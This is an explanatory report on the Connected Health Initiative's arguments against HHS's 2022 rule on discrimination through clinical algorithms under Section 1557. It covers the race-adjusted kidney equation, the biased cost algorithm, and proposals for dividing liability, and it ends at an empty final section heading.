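# The Connected Health Initiative and the Section 1557 rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms

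## What did the health department propose in 2022, and who is the Connected Health Initiative?

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance reform that the US Congress passed in 2010, bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), writes and enforces the rules under it. In August 2022 OCR proposed to apply the ban expressly to "clinical algorithms", its term for tools that guide health care decisions, from paper flowcharts to computer models. The Connected Health Initiative (CHI), a digital health coalition that belongs to a trade association of software companies, asked OCR to withdraw or rewrite that provision. OCR kept a revised version in the final rule of May 2024.

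### Whom Section 1557 binds

HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022), the notice that contains the proposal, defines the "covered entities" that must follow the law as recipients of federal financial assistance, HHS itself, and bodies that the Affordable Care Act created, such as the exchanges where people buy insurance. Recipients include hospitals, clinics, doctors' practices, pharmacies, nursing homes and insurers. If an organization's main business is health care, the ban on discrimination covers everything it does. The notice also proposed to count Medicare Part B, which pays for older people's outpatient care, as federal assistance. This reversed HHS's decades-old position and would extend the law to doctors who take no other federal health money.

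The definitions do not mention developers, the companies and institutions that build clinical algorithms. A software company comes under Section 1557 only if it receives federal assistance. Otherwise the duty falls on the hospital that uses the tool.

Congress gave Section 1557 the same enforcement mechanisms as four older civil rights laws, which deal with race, sex, age and disability. When OCR receives a complaint, it investigates and must first try to get the covered entity to comply voluntarily. If that fails, OCR can move to suspend or end the entity's federal funding, or refer the case to the Justice Department. It can also order the entity to remedy the effects of past discrimination. Patients can sue without waiting for OCR to act, a right that the Supreme Court recognized in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022).

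Neither of OCR's two earlier sets of rules under Section 1557 dealt with algorithms. The 2016 rules were broad, and the narrower 2020 rules repealed much of them.

### The text of § 92.210 and OCR's reasons for it

The new provision, § 92.210, was one sentence long. It barred a covered entity from discriminating on any of the six protected grounds "through the use of clinical algorithms in its decision-making".

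OCR called this "a new provision" but treated its substance as existing law. HHS wrote that the purpose was "to make clear" that the existing ban covers discrimination through an algorithm, and "not to prohibit or hinder the use of clinical algorithms". A lawsuit cited in the notice lends that reading some support. In October 2021, ten months before the proposal, a 22-year-old biracial man with kidney disease sued a hospital in Rochester, New York, under Section 1557 and Title VI, the 1964 ban on race discrimination in federally funded programs. He objected to a formula that adjusted his test result for race, which he said kept him from qualifying for a transplant. Patients could therefore bring such claims before any federal rule on clinical algorithms existed, though filing a case does not show that a court would accept the theory.

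OCR acted in response to several published studies on bias in widely used clinical tools and to complaints it received during the COVID-19 pandemic about state plans for rationing scarce treatment. Some of those plans relied on scoring systems that could screen out people with disabilities.

OCR advised covered entities to use algorithms to inform a clinician's judgment, never to replace it. It warned that those that "overly rely" on algorithms risk breaking the law, because overreliance may result in discrimination. The distinction it drew on liability became central to the dispute. A covered entity would not be liable for an algorithm it had not developed, but it would be liable for decisions it made in reliance on such an algorithm, even if it did not know how the algorithm worked. This distinction offers little protection to a hospital that buys its software, since hospitals buy such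 tools to make decisions with them.

### The kidney example

OCR's main example was a formula for kidney function. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A lower estimated GFR (eGFR) means worse kidney function.

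Race entered the calculation in 1999, with the first widely used equation. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, its developers justified the step by the notion that Black people have more muscle on average than white people, which the article calls a misconception without evidence behind it. A research consortium known as CKD-EPI brought out a more accurate equation in 2009. It drew on a development sample of more than 8,000 people and a validation sample of 3,896, by the figures in *Kidney function estimation equations*. But it too had a term for race. The inputs were creatinine, age, sex and race, and for a Black patient the last step was to multiply the result by 1.159, the factor that *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* gives:

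eGFR for a Black patient = 1.159 × eGFR for any other patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level

Suppose two patients differ only in race, and the equation without its race term gives both an eGFR of 18. The patient who is not Black has a reported eGFR of 18, while the Black patient's is 1.159 × 18, or about 20.9. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, patients in the United States can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR drops below 20, so only the patient who is not Black can begin. A Black patient's unadjusted figure had to fall below about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159) before the reported one fell below 20.

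*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, a cohort study of Black patients with chronic kidney disease, estimated the delay by comparing eGFR calculated with and without the race term. The term raised eGFR by 4.8 points on average. Without it, patients reached the threshold of 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner. In discussing the formula, HHS noted that Black Americans are about four times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure, and that they make up more than 35 percent of people on dialysis but 13 percent of the population.

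The evidence is mixed on whether the race term made the estimate less accurate. The cohort study compared both versions with directly measured filtration and found that the race-adjusted one matched less well and overestimated filtration near the transplant threshold. An earlier study of the same cohort covered the whole range of eGFR and found that leaving race out widened the gap between estimate and measurement. Both findings can be true, because a formula can be accurate on average but inaccurate near the threshold used for a decision.

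By the time OCR published its proposal in August 2022, kidney specialists had largely dealt with the problem. A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, set up in 2020, recommended calculating eGFR without race, and a new CKD-EPI equation left race out in 2021. In June 2022 the national transplant network required race-neutral estimates for all new registrations on the kidney waiting list, though not for Black patients already on it. In its proposal, OCR encouraged covered entities to adopt updated tools like the 2021 equation.

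The kidney formula was also an easy case because race was a visible term that anyone reading the equation could find and remove. OCR knew that bias can arise without such a term, when another variable stands in for a protected trait or merely correlates with it. Its example was the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a score that hospitals used in the pandemic to decide who should get scarce treatment first. The score rates how well several organ systems are working, and a high total predicts death and so lowers a patient's priority. HHS cited emerging research that this score and others like it frequently overestimate the mortality of Black patients.

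Disability raised a similar problem. One part of the score, the Glasgow Coma Scale, is based partly on whether patients speak comprehensibly and move on command. Someone with cerebral palsy may do badly on both for reasons unrelated to their chance of surviving the next few weeks. OCR wanted hospitals to adjust for that. It did not object to considering short-term survival itself, and it accepted that race can be used appropriately in some algorithms, such as those meant to find and correct health disparities.

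### What the proposal left open

The proposal did not include "clinical algorithm" among its formal definitions. OCR's commentary described "tools used to guide health care decision-making", ranging from simple flowcharts to complex computer models, with uses from diagnosis to allocating resources. That description seemed to include AI, but OCR also asked the public whether the provision should stay limited to clinical algorithms or extend to other automated tools, "such as artificial intelligence or machine learning". A hospital using a machine-learning model to predict sepsis therefore could not be sure whether § 92.210 already applied to it.

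OCR suggested steps but did not require any. It said covered entities "may choose" to write policies on how staff use algorithms, monitor the effects and train people. It also pointed to guidance from the American Medical Association, which advises doctors to forgo a tool they do not adequately understand and to ask whether anyone has tested it in different populations. OCR did not quantify "overly rely" either, so a clinician who followed a well-tested score nine times in ten could not tell whether the warning applied.

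The test for a violation was also loose. OCR said it would conduct a "fact-specific analysis" of each complaint, covering what the entity had decided in reliance on the algorithm and what it had done to make sure the result was not discriminatory. But it asked commenters which factors should count and what defenses an entity might have. Those are reasonable questions at the proposal stage, but the proposed provision was a one-sentence flat prohibition, and OCR had left open nearly everything a hospital would need to know to comply.

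### The Connected Health Initiative

CHI is the digital health arm of ACT | The App Association (ACT), whose website has more recently used the name Association for Competitive Technology. In *Comments of the Connected Health Initiative* (The App Association, 2023), filed with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ACT describes itself as a global trade association representing more than 5,000 small and medium-sized technology companies. CHI goes back at least to March 2016, when ACT's executive director, Reed (2016), told a House subcommittee about it in *Smart Health*.

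CHI's membership is broader than that of its parent, ACT. The App Association's *Connected Health Initiative*, a brief for Congress, lists physician groups, patient groups, device manufacturers, drug companies, software companies, venture capital firms and research universities. Some of these members build clinical algorithms, some invest in them and some use them on patients, but they share an interest in seeing the products adopted. The Connected Health Initiative's *Initiative Overview* states its aim as "to advance the uptake of digital health tools widely", and the brief for Congress calls for wider Medicare coverage of telehealth and tax advantages for health apps and wearable devices. CHI calls itself a not-for-profit that works by consensus, but in practice it is hard to separate from ACT. Both give the same Washington address, and Brian Scarpelli signed the 2023 filing as ACT's senior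 global policy counsel and the attached CHI letter as CHI's executive director.

The coalition had worked on AI before 2022. Its Healthcare AI Task Force began as a series of open roundtables, and after nearly a year of work it presented policy principles in Washington on February 1, 2019, as Scarpelli described in *Why Does Healthcare Need AI?* About 40 people from industry, medicine, patient groups and government attended. The task force also presented a position paper in favor of AI in health care and a glossary for policymakers. CHI later cited the principles to OCR as evidence that it had long supported human oversight of higher-risk health AI.

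Bloomberg reported on September 19, 2022, that Apple provides more than half of ACT's funding, in a story that the trade outlet PYMNTS summarized the same day. Four unnamed former ACT employees told Bloomberg that Apple also influences the group's policy positions. ACT confirmed the funding share, according to the games industry site Game World Observer, which names Intel, AT&T, Verizon and Verisign as other sponsors. The funding share is for ACT as a whole and the allegation is about its positions in general, so neither is evidence that Apple shaped what CHI wrote about Section 1557. Both do qualify ACT's description of itself as a voice for small developers.

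CHI made its case in a letter to HHS and OCR, which The App Association attached to its June 2023 NTIA filing. The letter is dated April 14, 2022, but the year must be a mistake, probably for 2023, because the letter discusses a proposal that OCR published in August 2022 and cites a February 2023 executive order. OCR had closed the comment period on October 3, 2022 and said it would not accept late comments. The letter, which offers "further consensus recommendations", therefore looks like a follow-up to the formal comment process rather than part of it.

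## What did CHI say about the duty to find and reduce bias?

In the letter that The App Association attached to its NTIA filing, CHI complained that OCR would ban discrimination through algorithms "without clarification on how to detect and mitigate potential algorithmic bias". The proposed text would hold a hospital responsible for biased results without specifying a test for bias or a passing result. Partly for that reason, CHI asked OCR to withdraw the provision or at least rewrite it.

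### The date of the letter

The "April 14" on the letter may well be right, with only the year wrong. CHI mentions a new proposal on decision support software from HHS's health IT office (ONC). HHS issued its health IT proposal in the week ending April 14, 2023, according to Alston & Bird's *Health Care Week in Review* (2023). CHI must have finished the letter by June 12, when ACT filed it with the NTIA. CHI also misdated other comments to ONC, which carry the date April 30, 2022, but quote a bulletin from July 2023.

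The letter may have followed up on an earlier CHI comment. Web searches do not turn one up, though OCR's docket (HHS-OS-2022-0012) may hold one. Whether CHI commented on time matters because an agency must respond to significant comments that arrive on time but can ignore a late letter. CHI had formed its view before comments closed. On September 29, 2022, in comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), The App Association's coalition cited the proposal as an example of "improper and infeasible approaches to AI liability".

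### The case for withdrawal

CHI said it supported the intent of the Section 1557 rule and shared OCR's concern about biased health AI. It then listed nine objections, several of them about the practical work of finding and fixing bias.

CHI said that OCR had not separated the root causes of the outcomes it wanted to prevent. CHI did not elaborate, but OCR's own examples support the point. A laboratory could fix the kidney formula by deleting one term, but a hospital worried about the organ failure score would have to recalibrate it or use something else. A flat ban covers both cases without specifying which repair a hospital should make.

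CHI also thought OCR was moving too early. Its members and others were still working on a consensus standard for validating that someone had identified and reduced bias, and on "test beds" where developers could apply it. Rules that name a particular technology might also go out of date faster than OCR could revise them. Hospitals rely on what the manufacturer says a product is for, and CHI said that they often cannot audit an AI tool they buy or the data behind it, and that asking them to try would add to the workload of clinicians already burning out.

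CHI also made a weaker objection, that the proposal did not account for algorithms that deliberately consider patient characteristics, for example to find people susceptible to a disease. OCR had already accepted in its commentary, though not in the text of § 92.210, that such uses can be appropriate.

The other objections were that OCR had given too little weight to patient consent and clear communication of a tool's risks, that it lacked the staff and expertise to investigate complaints about AI, that the threat of liability would discourage hospitals from using AI, and that new checks on machine translation would slow care.

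CHI argued that OCR did not need the provision because the general ban on discrimination already covers biased outcomes from algorithms. It wanted OCR to defer to bodies with more expertise, above all the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews AI-based medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. CHI said OCR should withdraw the provision and consult the industry and other agencies before trying again.

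This argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint about missing methods. If the general ban already covers algorithms, withdrawing § 92.210 would leave a hospital just as exposed to liability, and the hospital would know no more about how to look for bias. The complaint better supports guidance, or a duty that takes effect in stages, than withdrawal.

### The revisions CHI asked for instead

If OCR kept the provision, CHI wanted it to:

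- define the covered algorithms narrowly, as those that operate without human review, and leave out technology that only supports or informs a decision;
- exempt uses of AI that the FDA has already authorized and oversees;
- hold a covered entity liable only for algorithms that it designed, or that it knew or had reason to know were discriminatory;
- exempt real-time conversation from a separate proposal for human review of some machine translations, and weigh what patients would lose if hospitals gave up translation tools;
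- explore contracts in which developers assure covered entities that an algorithm does not discriminate, possibly with protection from liability for entities that have such contracts;
- wait one year before enforcing any AI-specific provision, and use the time for outreach and education.

CHI also asked for help with compliance whether or not OCR kept the provision.

The narrow definition would have changed the rule the most. CHI worried that OCR's description could cover a calendar tool that finds the next free appointment, or software that predicts when an office will run out of supplies. That criticism is fair, because OCR's term was loose, but CHI's replacement would have excluded OCR's main example, the kidney estimate, because a doctor sees the estimate and then decides what to do. CHI answered that the rest of Section 1557 would still prohibit discrimination where a clinician's judgment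 played a part.

Human review is also a poor safeguard against errors that show up only across many patients. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how the model performed overall. This example concerns accuracy, not racial bias, but a doctor trying to spot bias faces the same obstacle.

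The FDA exemption rests on the assumption that FDA oversight deals with bias well enough. The American College of Radiology also wanted OCR to talk to the FDA, but for a different reason. Its *ACR Provides Input for HHS Proposal Regarding Nondiscrimination During AI Use* (2022) urged OCR to learn from the agency about the limitations of AI devices already on the market.

### CHI's principles and the missing standard

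CHI did not object to looking for bias as such. Under the AI principles that The App Association attached to the same filing, policymakers should "require the identification, disclosure, and mitigation of bias". In its own principles for health AI, sent to NIST in September 2022, CHI said that algorithms and datasets should be auditable and that tools used in medical care need clinical validation.

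CHI's comments to NIST help explain why it nonetheless opposed OCR's provision. CHI told NIST that the consensus standard for validating bias mitigation was still in development. It repeated that sentence word for word in its letter to OCR more than six months later, and gave no completion date either time.

CHI also asked NIST to state that its risk management framework for AI, then in draft, was voluntary and not a baseline for judging behavior in lawsuits. ACT's 2023 filing recommended that framework as the basis for federal policy. CHI faulted OCR for offering hospitals no method, but it did not want courts to use NIST's framework, the most developed federal method, as a standard.

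These positions are consistent if developers, who know their own data, do the testing, and if the legal duty takes effect only once the industry has a standard. But the principles use the word "require" and include no such delay. If a requirement starts only when those it covers agree on a standard, they have little reason to hurry.

Under CHI's proposal for contracts, a developer would have to assure the hospital that its algorithm does not discriminate and that its inputs represent the local community. That promise would mean little unless developers could check both claims well enough to make it, and if they could, hospitals could ask to see the results.

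### A test case: the cost algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of bias in a health care algorithm, gives some idea of what a hospital could have found in 2022 without a consensus standard. It examined a widely used commercial tool for choosing which patients would get extra help with complex medical needs. Such tools reach about 200 million people a year in the United States, according to industry estimates cited in *Augmentation or erosion*.

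The programs had limited places, so health systems wanted to give them to the patients with the greatest medical need. The tool predicted each patient's future costs rather than their need, assuming that sicker people cost more. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, who had better access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

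Suppose two patients are equally ill, and each would need $10,000 of care a year. The white patient receives all of it, but the Black patient has trouble getting appointments and receives only $7,000 worth. A tool that predicts cost perfectly gives them scores of 10,000 and 7,000, so a program that takes patients with scores above 8,000 admits only the white patient. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later analysis of the case, calls this problem "label bias", meaning that the model predicts a distorted stand-in for what matters.

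An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this bias. The tool predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a 2025 study. To find the bias, an auditor needed each patient's score and race, plus a measure of health that did not depend on spending, such as the number of active chronic conditions. The auditor could then compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. To explain the gap in health, the auditor also had to know that the tool predicted costs.

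Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one academic hospital. They calculated that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients flagged for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. With the same number of places, about 2.6 times as many Black patients would have qualified. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also includes the two percentages.

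CHI's complaint is partly justified. A hospital that tested the tool only for accuracy would have approved it, and OCR's proposal did not warn against testing only for accuracy. A small clinic might have had too few Black patients to detect a difference. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* discusses this case and points out that compliance teams may also lack the training to choose the right measure of fairness. It also notes that the findings cover one algorithm at one medical center.

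But a hospital could use its own records to compare patients with equal scores, without the vendor's code or training data. CHI's claim that buyers often cannot audit their tools is therefore much weaker for this kind of test. The method had also been public for three years when OCR published its proposal. By 2022, researchers had applied its lesson in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which has reviewers ask whether what a model predicts is a fair proxy for patients' needs. The 2025 study identified the biased target from only 1,024 patient records, balanced by race.

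### What others told OCR

Health insurers came closest to CHI's position. In *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities Proposed Rule* (2022), the insurers' association AHIP asked OCR to delay finalizing the provision, hold a stakeholder process, and define its terms clearly. It said the health system was "still in the early stages" of being able to root out such bias. AHIP also offered a workable fallback in which OCR could treat an entity as compliant if it tested algorithms for bias before using them and audited them regularly afterward. That would answer CHI's complaint more directly than withdrawing the provision, and it assumes that insurers could already do some useful testing.

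AHIP added that nobody can detect bias without accurate, standardized demographic data. For example, an auditor with no record of race would have found nothing wrong with the cost algorithm. AHIP also wanted the definition to exclude insurers' financial and actuarial processes, but it would be hard to say whether that exclusion covered a tool that forecast spending in order to allocate care.

Hospitals asked for less than CHI did, even though the duty would fall on them. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organizations, did not seek withdrawal in its *AHA Comments to HHS on Nondiscrimination in Health Programs, Activities in Sec.1557* (2022). It said that if OCR adopted the flexible "overly rely" standard, the agency should keep in mind the risk of deterring beneficial uses. It gave the example of prostate cancer, which tends to cause illness and death earlier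 in Black men, probably because they have less access to early testing. The association wanted clinicians to still be able to take race into account in such cases.

The ACLU (2022), the civil liberties organization, took the opposite view, that race-based clinical algorithms had no place in medicine. It wanted OCR to define "clinical algorithms" and to extend the ban to every kind of automated decision system. One of its reasons was an AI tool that developers had trained on medical images only to help with diagnosis. The tool had also learned to recognize patients' self-reported race, even though it had no race term that could be deleted.

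The ACLU agreed with CHI that OCR should spell out what covered entities can do. It said they should check that they use each tool for its intended purpose and patients, and it blamed the cost algorithm's bias partly on hospitals that used a forecast of expenses to judge medical need. Before using a commercial tool that the FDA does not regulate, the ACLU said, covered entities should confirm that a peer-reviewed study has evaluated it on patients like their own. It also said they should test tools they build themselves and train clinicians in the limits of AI, and that HHS should keep a central database of algorithms suspected of discrimination.

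Attorneys general from California, Massachusetts, New York and 18 other states also supported the provision, calling it "welcome" because it put covered entities on notice, JD Supra reported.

The National Health Law Program (2022), a public interest law firm for low-income people, started from nearly the same premise as CHI, that "clear, reliable fixes to these problems have not yet been identified", but reached the opposite conclusion. It urged OCR not to create any safe harbor or defense, because a premature standard would be too lenient and would remove the liability that might push hospitals and insurers to fix their tools. It had seen such tools fail in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. In Arizona, an eligibility system overwrote information about immigration status and wrongly cut people from full benefits to emergency care only.

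The National Health Law Program also read the undefined term "clinical algorithm" differently from CHI. CHI feared that it could cover almost any software, while the firm feared that it would miss some of the pandemic rationing policies, which guided decisions without producing a score. The firm wanted covered entities to disclose, without being asked, where they use automated systems and how they test them for bias. But it doubted that transparency could do as much as CHI hoped, because few patients have the expertise or money to challenge a system even when they know about it.

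CHI and the National Health Law Program differed mainly over who should bear the risk while methods for detecting bias were immature. Under CHI's approach, patients would bear more of the harm from bias that nobody could yet detect. The National Health Law Program would have put that risk on covered entities, including small clinics that have little ability to test the algorithms they buy.

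## Who did CHI think should answer for a biased algorithm?

CHI thought the 2022 proposal put liability on the wrong party. The proposal would have made a hospital liable for a biased algorithm it bought, but usually not the company that built the algorithm, because Section 1557 covers few software companies.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights kept that division in 2024, explaining that § 92.210 applies to the users of a tool, while a separate rule from ONC, the health IT office, covers developers of certified health software. ONC's rule requires those developers to disclose information about their tools and how they manage risks, but it does not provide for compensating patients. A hospital that builds its own predictive model can fall under both rules.

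### A hospital buys a closed model

Suppose a hospital buys a commercial model that scores patients at discharge, and the hospital sends nurses to visit those with high scores. The developer keeps the code and training data secret. After a year, Black patients have received fewer visits than white patients who were just as ill.

The developer chose what the model would predict and whose records to train it on. Before the sale, only the developer could have known about or corrected a mistake in either choice.

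When the hospital bought the model, it could have asked for test results broken down by race and refused to buy without them, but it had no way to force the developer to provide them. OCR acknowledged in the 2024 rule that developers might not ordinarily share their training data and other inputs with covered entities.

The hospital then decided which patients to score and what score qualified a patient for a visit. If it used a model built for adults on teenagers, it created a problem the developer might never hear about. CHI accepted this point in the letter that The App Association attached to its NTIA filing, calling the organization deploying a tool "best positioned to understand the context and environment" of its use.

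The doctor discharging a patient could overrule a score that looked wrong, but could not see the pattern from single cases.

By the end of the year the hospital had the records it needed to find the bias with the kind of comparison that Obermeyer and colleagues made for the cost algorithm. The hospital could lower the cutoff, add another way to qualify or stop using the model. Only the developer could retrain the model or fix it for every other hospital that had bought it.

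CHI had identified a real gap in the 2022 proposal, which would have made the hospital answer for its decisions at every stage, including those that relied on design choices it could not see. But excusing the hospital entirely would have overlooked its own chances to prevent or find the bias.

### What the letter asked for on liability

CHI said three times in its letter that those in the "value chain", meaning everyone who builds, sells or uses a tool, should have appropriate incentives to reduce a risk if they have the knowledge and ability to do so. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized a similar idea, that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

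CHI objected that under OCR's proposal, a covered entity could become liable for discrimination discovered only after it had used a tool for some time, which gave it a strong reason to avoid AI altogether. It also complained that OCR might divide responsibility for discrimination differently from how the health system divides it for other AI risks, such as patient safety. CHI did not say how the health system divides responsibility for those risks, so it is hard to tell how much the two approaches would have differed.

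CHI's main remedy was to ask OCR not to hold anyone liable for an algorithm they did not design, unless they knew or had "reason to know" that it produced discriminatory results. In the heading above this request, CHI called for an "actual knowledge standard", which is a different standard. Under actual knowledge, the hospital in the example would not be liable until it learned of the bias. Under reason to know, it could become liable once a medical journal reported the same bias in the same model, even if nobody at the hospital had read the article.

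Requiring actual knowledge has a precedent in civil rights law. In *Gebser v. Lago Vista* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a student could win damages from a school district under Title IX for a teacher's harassment only if the district actually knew about it. Title IX is one of the four laws whose enforcement mechanisms Section 1557 borrows. CHI's request went further than *Gebser* because it would also have limited what OCR could enforce. OCR must first seek voluntary compliance, so a hospital would know about the alleged bias well before it lost any federal funding.

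A strict knowledge standard also gives a hospital a reason not to check for bias, because a hospital that never compares patients by race won't learn anything that could make it liable. The "reason to know" wording reduces this problem, and CHI's proposal would have been stronger if it had used that wording throughout.

CHI's other main idea was to use contracts, as HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does. Under HIPAA, a hospital that gives patient records to an outside firm must generally have a contract requiring the firm to protect them. The developer of an algorithm would sign a similar contract containing its assurances about the algorithm and a promise that it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk of discrimination. OCR could require such terms or offer a safe harbor from liability to covered entities that had them.

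One weakness in the comparison with HIPAA is that federal law has made those outside firms directly answerable to the government for parts of HIPAA since 2009, while OCR could not do the same to developers by regulation. When insurers complained about competitors that take no federal money, OCR replied that Section 1557 does not authorize it to make such companies comply, and the same reasoning applies to a software company.

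CHI also predicted that if the proposal took effect unchanged, covered entities would probably write these contracts anyway to protect themselves. That prediction weakens its complaint about incentives, because a hospital that faces liability has good reason to demand promises from its suppliers, and a supplier that makes them has a reason to test for bias.

### What CHI told other agencies

In its September 2022 comments to NIST, The App Association's coalition objected to "improper and infeasible approaches to AI liability". The only example it cited was OCR's proposal, and it did not explain why that proposal was infeasible. It asked NIST to avoid such approaches in its own risk framework and to raise the matter with other agencies.

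ACT told the NTIA in June 2023 that OCR's approach was one-size-fits-all and had "nominal public benefit at best". The criticism is partly right, because OCR had proposed the same rule for a paper flowchart and a machine-learning model, with no lighter treatment for low-risk tools. But OCR also planned to judge each complaint on its facts, which would have let it treat a small clinic differently from a large hospital chain.

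CHI repeated the charge almost word for word in comments to ONC in October 2024. OCR had published its final rule five months earlier, but CHI still cited the 2022 notice and wrote of a "proposed approach". The comments therefore give little idea of what CHI thought of the final rule.

CHI published its Health AI Roles & Interdependency Framework in early 2024. CHI told ONC that the framework defines the groups that develop, distribute, deploy and use health AI, and suggests how each can support safety, ethical use and fairness. CHI called the underlying idea "shared responsibility". Inside Health Policy reported that the framework was circulating among federal agencies and that CHI hoped they and lawmakers would use it to draft liability policies. In March 2024, ACT | The App Association called on the government to use the framework as a baseline for health AI.

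CHI's letters to OCR, NIST and ONC show in more detail what it expected of each group:

- Developers should document their methods, describe a tool's intended uses and risks truthfully, take steps against disparities, and use feedback to track problems after release.
- Organizations that deploy a tool should manage local safeguards such as human review, and get assurances from the developer.
- Clinicians should oversee higher-risk tools, and should answer for a tool designed by someone else only if they knew or had reason to know that it discriminated.

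This is a sensible division of the work, and it fits the hospital example fairly well. But it doesn't settle who is liable when someone fails to do their part. A developer who ignores the role a framework suggests faces no penalty unless a contract or another law imposes one.

This division of responsibility also depends on developers sharing what they know, and CHI was ambivalent about that. It told ONC that adoption would go best if everyone in the value chain had as much information as possible about limitations, risks and liability. It also wanted ONC to make clear that required public disclosures do not include trade secrets. These positions are compatible because a developer can give a hospital information in confidence. But CHI also worried that makers of electronic health record systems would have to ask outside developers for proprietary information, and might drop those developers'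 tools to avoid liability. A hospital trying to check a closed model may need some of that proprietary information too.

### Would liability have moved to developers?

Suppose, to use invented figures, that bias in the nurse-visit model does $1 million of harm to the hospital's patients. The developer could have prevented the bias for $50,000, while the hospital could have found it and worked around it for $300,000. By CHI's principle, the developer should have the incentive to act, because it could have avoided the harm for less than the hospital could.

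| Arrangement | Who answers to patients | Who has a financial reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 proposal, no contract | Hospital | Hospital, which would spend $300,000 to avoid a $1 million loss |
| 2022 proposal, developer agrees to cover the hospital's losses | Hospital, which then recovers from the developer | Developer, who would spend $50,000 |
| CHI's knowledge limit, hospital unaware of the bias | Nobody | Nobody |
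| CHI's safe harbor, developer promises that the model is fair | Nobody | Developer, but only weakly |

The safe harbor gives the developer a weak incentive to keep its promise to the hospital. If the law protects the hospital from patients' claims, the hospital loses almost nothing when the developer breaks that promise, so it has little reason to sue. The patients are not parties to the contract and usually could not enforce it themselves.

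The table leaves out claims that patients might bring for malpractice or under the rest of Section 1557. CHI also did not work out the terms of the safe harbor, which OCR could have made conditional on real testing. Even so, CHI's requests would clearly have reduced users' liability, and would have moved it to developers only through contracts. A contract without a safe harbor, which leaves the hospital liable but passes the cost to the developer, comes closest to CHI's own principle.

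The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) seems to favor that arrangement too. In the insurance section of the 2024 rule, it wrote that covered entities "cannot outsource or contract away their civil rights obligations" through agreements with subcontractors. If OCR takes the same view of software suppliers, a hospital and its supplier can decide by contract who finally bears the cost, but the hospital still has to answer to patients and OCR.

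CHI's position reflected more than developers' self-interest. CHI proposed the contracts even though a hospital chain could demand promises that a developer with five employees couldn't afford to honor. A small clinic has the opposite problem, because a large supplier can refuse its terms. The physician groups among CHI's members also had their own reasons to want less liability for users.

### Doctors, radiologists and state attorneys general

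In the 2024 rule, OCR summarized comments that the provision would force covered entities "to police their own supply chains" and add to clinicians' burnout. Both points appear in CHI's letter in nearly the same words. CHI or an ally may have filed similar text before the deadline, or OCR may have considered CHI's letter even though it was late. Another commenter wanted physicians to be liable only when a reasonable physician would know, or should have known, that an algorithm's inputs and logic were likely to discriminate.

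Doctors' groups and their insurers made the argument to Congress. The Health Coalition on Liability and Access (2023) wrote to the leaders of two committees on October 30 that it supported OCR's aim but "adamantly" opposed threatening health professionals with liability to achieve it. The 24 signers included the American Medical Association and ten malpractice insurers. They argued that a bias might stay hidden for years, so clinicians would face an unlimited period of liability for something they had neither caused nor known about. They predicted that clinicians would stop using algorithms altogether, and that the patients OCR wanted to protect would lose the benefits.

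The unlimited period is an exaggeration. Patients normally have 180 days to complain to OCR, although OCR can extend the deadline and a hospital that keeps using a biased tool keeps making new decisions with it. The coalition also gave no data for its prediction that clinicians would abandon algorithms. Unlike CHI, it did not suggest that anyone else should answer for the bias, so its proposal would have left patients with fewer people to hold responsible.

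The American College of Radiology worried that an investigator might see age discrimination when a doctor was only following an AI tool's label. Developers have built some tools only for certain groups, such as adults, and the FDA has cleared them on that basis. The College asked for more public information about AI devices so that users could comply. After OCR published the final rule, the College reminded members of its earlier warning that providers may not be able to get the training and testing data that would help them identify a risk of bias.

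In later comments, the American College of Radiology pointed out that the FDA has authority over only some clinical AI tools. Many others have no regulator within HHS, or are features of health record systems that ONC certifies under a voluntary program. CHI's proposal to exempt FDA-authorized tools would therefore have left hospitals liable for the unreviewed ones, which they often know least about.

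Twenty-two attorneys general, including the District of Columbia's, welcomed OCR's provision and did not think it created a new liability. They called it a "clarification and communication" of an existing duty, according to JD Supra, and expected it to make the health sector invest more in reviewing and auditing algorithms. If they were right about the law, CHI's knowledge limit would have removed protection patients already had.

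The attorneys general also said that states could adopt broader or more specific protections. California had already opened an inquiry that also began with the users. Its attorney general asked 30 hospitals to list the commercial tools they used for tasks ranging from making clinical decisions to scheduling operating rooms, as a first step in finding out whether such tools had discriminatory effects. Even if OCR had granted everything CHI asked for, hospitals could still have faced claims under state law.

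Small health businesses were still asking for protection more than three years later. In December 2025, HHS asked how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, replied that small health businesses had raised concerns about liability, safe harbors, training, payment and unclear regulation.

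## What did the 2024 rule require, and how far did it meet CHI's objections?

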